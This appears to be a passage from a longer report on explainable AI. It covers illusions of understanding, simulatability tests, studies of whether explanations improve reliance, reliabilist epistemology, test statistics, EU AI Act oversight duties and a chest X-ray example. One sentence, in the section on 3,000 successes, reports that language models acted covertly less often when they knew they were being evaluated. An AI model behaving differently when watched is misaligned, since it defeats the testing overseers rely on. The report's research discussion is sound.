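Rozenblit and Keil's experiments from 2002 are the best-known evidence that people misjudge their own understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure:

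1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

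People rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after trying to explain them. They had overestimated this understanding more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so the result isn't just general overconfidence.

One possible cause is that people answer an easier question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. A person who can operate a zipper may therefore rate herself highly on knowing how it works.

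The usual interpretation is that trying to explain a zipper shows people the gaps in what they know about zippers. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* by asking 240 people to rate how well they understood six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. Ratings fell for both the device they had explained and the other five. That experiment had no control group, and people often give lower ratings the second time anyway. Two later experiments added a group who copied out a text instead of explaining anything. Meyers and colleagues report that in all three experiments, explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of how well they understood other things.

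So a lower rating may partly reflect a general loss of confidence. Asking an engineer to explain a network is a good way to make her more cautious, but her new rating still doesn't measure how well she understands it.

### The same illusion with explanations of AI

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people using SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the features. Participants played lenders who could see a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. The model was a random forest that combined the votes of 100 decision trees. A table showed 16 loan requests at a time and shaded each feature red or blue, depending on whether it had raised or lowered the estimate. Forty people did the study with a moderator, and 107 did it alone online.

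Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. A rating of 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the features.

| Stage | Average rating with a moderator | Average rating alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the model's estimates | (not asked) | 4.33 |
| After exploring SHAP's explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
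| After a test with eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the correct answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Six of the test questions asked which of five ranges the model's estimate would fall into, and two asked which of three borrowers would get the highest or lowest estimate. Someone who guessed would get about

$$6 \times \tfrac{1}{5} + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.87$$

questions right. The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so both had learned something, but not much.

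The moderated group's ratings fell when they tried to explain the model, as in the original experiments. The online group's ratings hardly changed until they saw how badly they had done, and then they fell too. This drop is weaker evidence of an illusion of depth, since anyone who gets three questions out of eight right has a reason to lower her rating. A rating of 4 also doesn't imply that someone can place an estimate within the right 20 percentage points. Still, the online group rated themselves 4.33 before they had seen any explanation, which suggests that such ratings are a poor measure of what people have learned.

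Researchers still use people's ratings of their own understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised users' perceived understanding of an AI system's decisions, with a standardised effect of 0.47, and also raised their perceived trust. The users' understanding may really have improved, but Chromik's participants also rated their understanding higher after seeing explanations, and then got most of the questions wrong.

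*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) describes two ways the illusion could do harm. First, explanations make people feel that they understand a system, and people mistake that feeling for the ability to change what the system does. Second, someone who has used an AI assistant for weeks may think she knows how it works and skip its explanations, then have no idea what went wrong when it does something unexpected.

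### Whether scientists are safe from it

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argued in 2009 that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists have the same illusion. AI may make the illusion worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, citing Lisa Messeri among others, suggests that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system. They may also think an answer is deep because they regard its source as an authority. A biologist who can get an explanation of any pathway in seconds may stop noticing which pathways she could explain herself.

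In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) points out that every scientific explanation is incomplete and asks whether all scientists therefore suffer from illusions of understanding. He thinks they can avoid this by treating explanations as provisional and trying to refute them. He recommends formal models and preregistration (publishing hypotheses and a planned analysis before collecting data). This seems right, because an incomplete explanation misleads only people who think it is complete. Before removing part of a network, the engineer could similarly write down what she expects to happen.

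### Predicting a model's outputs

Simulatability is how well a person can work out what a model will do on a given input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, describe two ways to test it, adapted from a proposal by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output on new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict its output for an altered version of that input. Researchers test whether an explanation helps by comparing people's accuracy with and without it.

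Accuracy alone can be very misleading. Suppose the bank's network approves 900 of 1,000 applicants. Someone who always says "approve" is right 90% of the time without knowing anything else about the network. If *a* is a person's accuracy and *b* is the accuracy of the best simple guess, the share of the remaining gap that she closes is

$$\frac{a - b}{1 - b} = \frac{0.92 - 0.90}{1 - 0.90} = 0.2$$

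A score of 92% therefore closes only a fifth of the gap. It can also hide large differences between people:

| | Approvals predicted correctly | Refusals predicted correctly | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Accuracy if half are refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 900 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 92% | 60% |
| Jon | 840 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 92% | 87% |

Jon knows much more than Ida about what gets an application refused, but only a test with equal numbers of approvals and refusals shows this.

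People can also predict an accurate model's outputs by working out the right answers themselves. Hase and Bansal used a network that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative and was right about 81% of the time, so anyone who could tell whether a critic liked a film would predict about 81% of its outputs. To prevent this, they chose test items so that the network was wrong on half of them and its outputs were half positive and half negative. A person who judged every review correctly, or who always guessed the same output, would then score 50%.

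### Which explanations helped people predict

Hase and Bansal tested 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of models that judged film reviews or estimated from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. The test inputs never came with explanations, because an explanation can give away the output. The researchers collected 2,166 responses in 39 tests.

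They compared LIME with three other methods and a combination of all four. Anchor gives a rule under which the model nearly always produces the same output. Prototype shows the most similar known example. Decision boundary shows a series of small edits that would reverse the output. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, grouping the same responses first by type of data and then by type of test.

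| Explanation | Text | Personal details | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant (p = 0.014 and p = 0.032). Even these are uncertain, because in 20 comparisons at the 5% level, one would be significant on average even if no explanation helped. The 95% interval for LIME's improvement runs from about 2 to 20 points. The study gives little reason to assume that an explanation works until someone has tested it, though it doesn't prove that the other methods are useless.

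One of the failures shows that an accurate explanation can be no help in predicting a model's output. The network classified a review as positive, and Anchor attributed this to the word "bittersweet". In the altered version, "bittersweet" became "teary" and two other words changed. Anchor's rule applies only to reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it couldn't be used to predict the new output. The output changed to negative, and only 7 of 13 predictions made with the various explanations were right.

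The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. On text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the ratings may have been unrelated to how well people predicted. The combined explanations got some of the highest ratings but didn't clearly improve predictions.

### Seeing how a model works and missing its mistakes

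*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants saw flats in New York City and a model's estimates of their prices. Like the model of flat prices at the start of this report, it was a weighted sum, with either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the weights and others saw a black box. On all but one of the test flats, the rounded estimates were the same for everyone, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

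In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its estimates best. Those who saw all eight weights did worse than everyone else, including people who saw a black box. Somewhat like the woman with the printout, they had all the numbers but no easy way to use them.

The last flat in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was much too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high.

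Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the odd combination of rooms because the display gave them too much to look at. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note saying that the flat was unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. This supports their explanation, but it also means the result isn't clear evidence that people lacked understanding, since they may have been able to see the problem once they looked. Still, a test of predictions alone would have ranked the two-feature model with visible weights as the best understood, and would not have shown that its users were missing a serious mistake.

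### Language models in place of people

Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers now often test AI models instead. For example, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model to predict another's outputs, and treats an explanation as useful to people if it improves those predictions. This relies on earlier findings that scores from such tests correlate with people's judgments of how useful explanations are.

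In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, with and without three types of explanation. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the classifiers were wrong on half the test items. Explanations made only a small difference for three of the four language models.

The language models matched more than 70% of the classifier's outputs on several sets of texts, even when they saw only a description of the task and the names of the categories, and nothing about the classifier. Someone who always gave the correct category would match only 50%, so the models must also have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Presumably the same texts are hard for both. Balancing a test therefore removes the advantage of knowing the right answers, but a predictor can still score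 well by making mistakes similar to the classifier's.

Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_0" created another shortcut. Poché and colleagues made up an "explanation" that only revealed which category each label stood for, such as "surgeon" for Class_0. It scored higher than every real explanation they tried, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

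These results are about language models, and people may use explanations differently. But people also know which reviews sound positive, and they may misread the same sarcastic reviews that a classifier does. A fair comparison would include people who have never seen the model. If these people predict its outputs as well as those who have studied it, the test isn't measuring understanding of the model.

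### A test that is harder to pass by pattern-matching

Suppose Omar has reviewed 500 of the bank's decisions and noticed that the network nearly always approves homeowners. The network actually compares debt with income, and the bank's homeowners usually have small debts for their income. Omar could predict the network's decisions very well, even on a balanced set of real applicants. But if someone changes only "tenant" to "homeowner" on a refused applicant's form, he will expect an approval and the network will refuse again. He is much like the orbit network, which could continue an undisturbed orbit but got the forces wrong.

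Altered inputs help only if the alterations vary. If every question in the test changes home ownership, and Omar sees the results as he goes, he will soon learn that ownership makes no difference without learning which other inputs matter. The questions should therefore include kinds of change he hasn't practised, several changes at once, and changes that have no effect.

A better test would also ask about the model's limits and its mistakes. For the two-feature model of flat prices, the questions might be:

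| What the question tests | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Which of these two flats will get the higher estimate? | The one with the larger weighted sum of bathrooms and floor area |
| Intervention | The owner turns the study into a second bedroom. How does the estimate change? | It doesn't, because bathrooms and floor area stay the same. |
| Limits | Which of these flats will the model overprice most? | The one with one bedroom and three bathrooms |
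| Missing information | Do these weights show why buyers pay more for a second bathroom? | No |
| Mistakes | Why was that estimate too high, and what would correct it? | The model adds the full amount for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. It needs to take the number of bedrooms per bathroom into account. |

Testers should accept "the explanation doesn't give that information" as an answer when it is true. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) examines whether people notice when an explanation lacks the information they want, or fill the gap with unfounded assumptions. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes adding a second explanation that covers what people are likely to infer wrongly from the first. A test with questions about missing information could show whether the second explanation helps.

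A person's explanation of a model's mistake should lead to a prediction that someone can check. If she says the model overpriced a flat because of its bathrooms, she should be able to say which other flats it will overprice. This makes the test harder to pass with a fluent story. Someone who has trouble putting things into words could point to the flats instead.

The test also needs enough questions. On a balanced test with 32 yes-or-no items, a person who guesses gets 22 or more right about 2.5% of the time, and 21 or more about 5.5% of the time. A score of 20 out of 32 is therefore weak evidence that a person knows anything about the model. Kelp's account implies that the pass mark should depend on what the person needs to do with the model.

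The evidence for these additions is uneven. The result with the flats is the best support for asking about limits, because it held up in a repeat experiment and a test of predictions would have missed it. Hase and Bansal's results suggest that predicting altered inputs is a separate ability, since Prototype improved it by 9.5 points while accuracy on new inputs fell by 2.6, though both figures have wide margins of error. Asking why a model made a mistake has less support, because neither these two studies nor Chromik's scored people on it.

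None of these studies compared a test of this kind with a simpler one. Researchers could give both tests to people who have studied the same model, then change the data and ask them to find and repair the resulting fault. If the simpler test predicted success just as well, the extra questions wouldn't be worth asking.

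## How much understanding reliance requires

Relying on a system means acting on its output without checking it independently. Sailors rely on tide tables this way, and most patients rely on medicines without knowing how they work. This is usually sensible, so a person who relies on a model needn't always understand it. But philosophers disagree about whether someone else must understand it, and what that person must understand.

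### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieves pain until John Vane found the main mechanism in 1971. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for over half a century to steady patients' moods, and they still aren't sure why it works. Doctors were justified in using both drugs because they had good evidence of what the drugs did.

Theories about mechanisms have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing the breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking out more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that patients survived just as long after smaller operations. In another trial, researchers tried to protect people at high risk of lung cancer by giving them beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. More of these people got lung cancer, and more died,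 than in the comparison group.

People who think a track record is enough apply the same reasoning to models. If an opaque model detects more cancers than a transparent one, a hospital that chooses the transparent one will miss cancers it could have found. Where the theory of a disease is weak, an explanation that fits the theory is also poor evidence that the model is right.

This is a good argument if researchers have tested both models on the kind of patients who will depend on them. But doctors who use a model can be more or less accurate than the model itself. Suppose the opaque model is right for 92% of patients and the transparent one for 90%. If doctors can correct a third of the transparent model's mistakes without adding any of their own, they will be right for about 93.3% of patients. Researchers have to measure whether doctors can do this.

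### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who developed it, compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup makes it likely that the next will be good too only if it came from a reliable machine, not by luck from a bad one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, one attraction of the view is that it can explain justification without relying on ideas such as evidence or knowledge.

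Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply this to computer simulations that have too many steps for anyone to follow. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable. They describe four sources of evidence for this:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
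- robustness analysis, which checks whether quite different models give the same result;
- the past successes and failures of the techniques used to build the simulation;
- the knowledge of experts.

For example, researchers simulated a flu epidemic in Italy with two programs, one representing individual people and the other representing whole populations and the travel between them. The epidemic peaked at almost the same time in both, which is some reason to believe the timing, although the share of people infected differed by 5–10%.

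Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms*, use the same theory to argue that doctors can have good reason to trust the results of an opaque medical model. They don't think this settles what a doctor ought to do with the results.

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and denies that reliability is just past success. He discusses a network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used ID photos of about 1,850 people, and the network scored 0.954 on a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing gets 0.5. Durán says this score doesn't justify believing that a person is a criminal, since what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions that have nothing to do with faces. He also thinks looking inside the network wouldn't help, because it would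 only show which features produced the score.

Durán is right about the score, but his claim about looking inside the network goes too far. If the photos of criminals came from different sources than the other photos, the network might have sorted the faces by lighting or expression. Seeing what it relied on could then have exposed the fault.

So computational reliabilism still requires some understanding. The user doesn't have to follow the program, but someone has to know enough about crime to see that a high score isn't enough here. Durán and Formanek also require reasons for trusting the tests themselves. For example, nobody should trust a simulation of segregation like Schelling's if the starting positions come from a faulty random number generator. They admit they can't say where this chain of checks ends.

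Grote, Genin and Sullivan raise another problem for computational reliabilism in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. Expert judgement and past success are good evidence of reliability in a field that has settled standards for using its tools. But machine-learning models disrupt those standards. For example, people still dispute how much judges should rely on computer estimates of risk. Computational reliabilism may therefore assume the standards it is supposed to supply.

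### When the record stops applying

A model's test score is good evidence only about cases like those in the test, and only if the developers didn't use the test cases to choose the model. Grote and colleagues explain that the cases a model is used on can change for several reasons. When the virus that causes COVID-19 mutated, many early symptoms became less useful for predicting who had it. A model can also change the thing it predicts, as when a government orders a lockdown because of a forecast. And a model may have learned a shortcut, such as using the notes in the margins of medical images, which fails at a hospital that doesn't write such notes.

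Someone who knows that the model uses the notes can foresee this failure, but anyone relying only on the model's track record won't discover it until enough patients have been misdiagnosed.

Yet people can discover the limits of a record by collecting more records. By 1980 doctors had used aspirin for about eighty years. Researchers then linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections, by comparing children who had the illness with similar children who didn't. They did this without knowing how aspirin might contribute to the illness. This method works if someone keeps looking, but it can detect a harm only after some people have suffered it.

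Reliabilists also face what philosophers call the generality problem. The process that produces a belief belongs to many types, and some may be reliable while others aren't. The mole program's answer for a patient with dark skin comes from "the program", which is right about most patients, but also from "the program applied to dark skin", which may be wrong much of the time. Grote and colleagues mention a proposal to judge reliability only in circumstances similar to the present one. That seems sensible, but people need to know something about the program, or have the right test results, to know that skin colour affects its accuracy and the patient's shoe size doesn't.

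### What 3,000 successes show

If a model fails in a proportion *p* of cases, and its failures are independent of each other, the chance that it passes *n* trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. Suppose it passes 3,000 trials. To find the highest failure rate that fits this result at the 95% confidence level, set the chance equal to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

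The developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails in at most about 0.1% of cases. If the true rate were higher, they would see a run with no failures less than 5% of the time. For a large number *n* of test cases, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

The limit depends on the trials being independent. If the trials are 3,000 photographs of 300 patients, and the model tends to get all of a patient's photographs right or all of them wrong, the photographs may provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials. The limit is then about 1%.

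The limit also holds only for cases like those tested. Suppose 1% of real cases are of a kind that the tests left out, and the model fails on half of them. Its overall failure rate is then at least

$$0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.5\%$$

which is five times the supposed maximum. More tests of the same sort wouldn't help. After three million successes the calculated limit would be 0.0001%, and the true rate would still be at least 0.5%. But if the developers had drawn their 3,000 trials at random from real use, about 30 would have been of the missing kind, and a perfect run would have had a chance of less than one in three million.

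Understanding a model matters less when developers can test it on a random sample of real cases, and more when they can't, for example before anyone has used the model or when the dangerous cases are too rare to sample. It also matters when someone is trying to make the model fail, because a thief who finds the one input in a thousand that fools a security system can use it every time.

Language models add another difficulty, because they may behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found that awareness of being evaluated made models less likely to act covertly.

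### The cost of being wrong

How low a failure rate has to be depends on what a failure costs. If relying on a model saves an amount *b* in each case, and each failure costs *c*, relying on it pays on average when

$$p < \frac{b}{c}$$

Suppose a model saves a clerk £2 of work per form. If a mistake costs £200, the model is worth relying on as long as it fails less than 1% of the time, and about 300 trials without a failure would be good evidence of this. If a mistake costs £20,000, the failure rate has to be below 0.01%, and equally good evidence would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. When developers can't run that many, they need some other reason to believe failures are rare, and knowing how the model works may provide one.

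Inductive risk is the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Many philosophers of science think that scientists should require more evidence for a hypothesis when a mistake would do more harm. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, argues that the same applies to using a model to explain something. As the potential harm rises, researchers need stronger evidence that the model is linked to the world and that they have correctly identified what the model relies on.

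Sullivan's examples include a network for handwritten digits and the one that estimated sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. A mistake about what the digit network relies on would do little harm. But people have used theories that faces reveal character to justify racism and eugenics, and gay people suffer discrimination in much of the world. Researchers should therefore demand much better evidence before they accept that the second network has found a link between orientation and the shape of the face. Sullivan thinks they should use a more reliable method of examining it even if that method needs far more computing power.

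Sullivan argues in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (2022) that whether a person understands at all can depend on what is at stake. In her example, Zoe and Thijs use the same website to look for a flat, and it shows them listings chosen by "users like you". Zoe needs a flat soon and has reason to worry that the site filters listings by nationality. Thijs has six months and no such worry. Sullivan thinks Zoe has to be able to answer more what-if questions about the site than Thijs does to count as understanding its recommendations.

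As with the student in a room full of experts, it seems simpler to say that the stakes change how well Zoe needs to understand the site, not how well she does. This also keeps understanding a model separate from using it, as Sullivan does. Her paper on inductive risk is about explanation and understanding, not use, and she allows that high stakes might sometimes reduce the need for transparency in use. For example, if a patient will probably die unless treated within the hour, and an opaque model has by far the best record of choosing the right treatment, waiting for an explanation is the bigger risk.

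### Having to answer for a decision

People who rely on a model with an excellent record may still lack the reasons they owe to others. Sullivan compares two opaque models that use a person's postcode. One helps doctors choose patients for extra cancer screening, and the postcode matters because of old industrial pollution. The other helps judges decide on parole, and the postcode matters because the police make more arrests there. A doctor can reasonably tell a patient that people from her area have a higher risk. But if a judge tells a prisoner that people from his area are often arrested again, the prisoner can fairly reply that this isn't about him.

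To answer the prisoner's complaint, the judge needs to know which factors affected the model's prediction, so that she can exclude reasons the law forbids and give reasons that apply to him. More accurate predictions or a convincing story written afterwards wouldn't be enough, and a general description of the model may not be either.

Accountability doesn't always require an explanation of how a result was produced. A laboratory can justify a blood test result by showing that it used an approved machine, checked the machine that morning and followed the instructions. Patients are entitled to a correct result, but usually not to an explanation of the chemistry. People most need reasons when a decision treats them as deserving a penalty, or denies them something and they could challenge the denial.

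### Whether explanations improve reliance

People who rely on a model well accept its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. A single accuracy score can hide a failure at one of these, just as it hid the difference between Ida and Jon. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and a person decides whether to accept each answer. These invented results show what an explanation might do:

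| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Person's final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 78 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 82 |

The explanations improve the person's score, but she now misses 14 of the model's mistakes instead of 10. If those mistakes are the ones that do serious harm, she was better off without the explanations.

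In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The help improved their results. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the system's advice, whether it was right or wrong, but didn't improve their results further.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) suggests that people weigh the effort of checking an AI system's answer against the benefit. In five experiments with 731 people, participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI system. Explanations could reduce their acceptance of wrong answers when the task was hard and the explanation made the answer easier to check. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced it. But people can check a route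 through a maze without understanding the system that proposed it. The explanations worked by making it easier for people to check answers themselves instead of relying on the system, which is useful only where people can recognise a correct answer.

In a broader review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. Working together tended to improve on both when people were better than the AI, but tended to produce worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. The experiments used many kinds of explanation and mostly older systems, so a particular explanation may still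 help.

Language models make the problem worse because they can write fluent explanations for wrong answers. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People again did better when they had something to check, relying less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

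These experiments mostly test brief explanations of single answers, so they don't show that understanding a model is useless. A person who has studied where a model fails might reject wrong advice more often than someone who reads an explanation beside each answer. But a hospital shouldn't assume that showing its doctors explanations will make them rely on a model appropriately.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

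The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has special rules for high-risk systems, such as those banks use to judge whether people can repay a loan. Article 13 requires providers to make such a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. In the instructions, providers must describe the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances that could make it dangerous and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people.

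Article 14 is about the people who oversee the system. Its provider must design it so that they can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate,

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and watch for unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- stop it safely.

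Neither article requires an overseer to understand the system's internal workings. The loan officer wouldn't have to know what any unit in the bank's network does, but she would have to know which kinds of applicants it tends to misjudge. How much she must understand depends on the risks and on how the bank uses the network, which fits the idea that the task determines how much understanding is enough.

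The weak point is that people may be able to understand a system without actually understanding it. A provider can supply clear instructions that nobody absorbs, and the experiments on explanations give little reason to think that knowing about overreliance prevents it. Article 26 helps somewhat, since it requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank could check their competence by giving them cases where the network is wrong and counting how many they catch.

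These rules don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems with uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring. For AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, which in the original Act included medical devices, it moved them to 2 August 2028.

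### A diagnostic model

Suppose a hospital uses a model that flags chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat this condition by putting a tube into the chest to let the air out. In the developer's test images, 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a tube, as they did in the training images, so the model learned partly to look for tubes. It flags 95% of collapsed lungs in patients with a tube and 55% in patients without one. Its overall detection rate in the test is therefore

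$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 55\% = 87\%$$

Doctors in the emergency department mostly see patients who haven't had treatment, and for them the rate is only 55%.

A clinician there has to understand what it means when the model doesn't flag an X-ray. Suppose 2% of the patients she sends for X-rays have a collapsed lung, and the model wrongly flags 5% of the others. If she believes the 87% figure, she will put the chance that an unflagged patient has a collapsed lung at

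$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.13}{0.02 \times 0.13 + 0.98 \times 0.95} \approx 0.3\%$$

With the correct rate of 55%, 0.13 becomes 0.45 and the chance more than triples, to about 1%. She needs to know that the model misses nearly half of untreated collapsed lungs, so that she still examines the X-ray herself, but she doesn't need to know how it computes its score. If she orders another scan, she should be able to explain why from the patient's symptoms and the image.

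The hospital has to understand how its own patients differ from those in the developer's test. It could run the model on old X-rays from its emergency department and count the results separately for patients with and without a tube. It should expect the model to flag about 55 of 100 untreated collapsed lungs, which would make the problem obvious. It also has to find out whether its doctors do better with the model than without it, since a doctor who sees no flag may look less carefully. And it needs someone to keep counting once the model is in use, especially when the hospital buys a new scanner.

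The developer has to understand why the model misses these patients. Its engineers could take X-rays that show a tube, digitally remove the tube and see whether the score falls, then add a tube to X-rays of healthy lungs and see whether the score rises. If both happen, they know that the model responds to the tube, and they can retrain it on more images of untreated patients. They may never learn what every unit does, but they should know enough to predict which other patients the model will miss, and test those predictions.

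The developer also has to tell the hospital its findings in terms clinicians can use, such as "it misses 45% of collapsed lungs in patients without a chest tube". Once the engineers retrain the model, that figure no longer applies, and the hospital has to test the model again.
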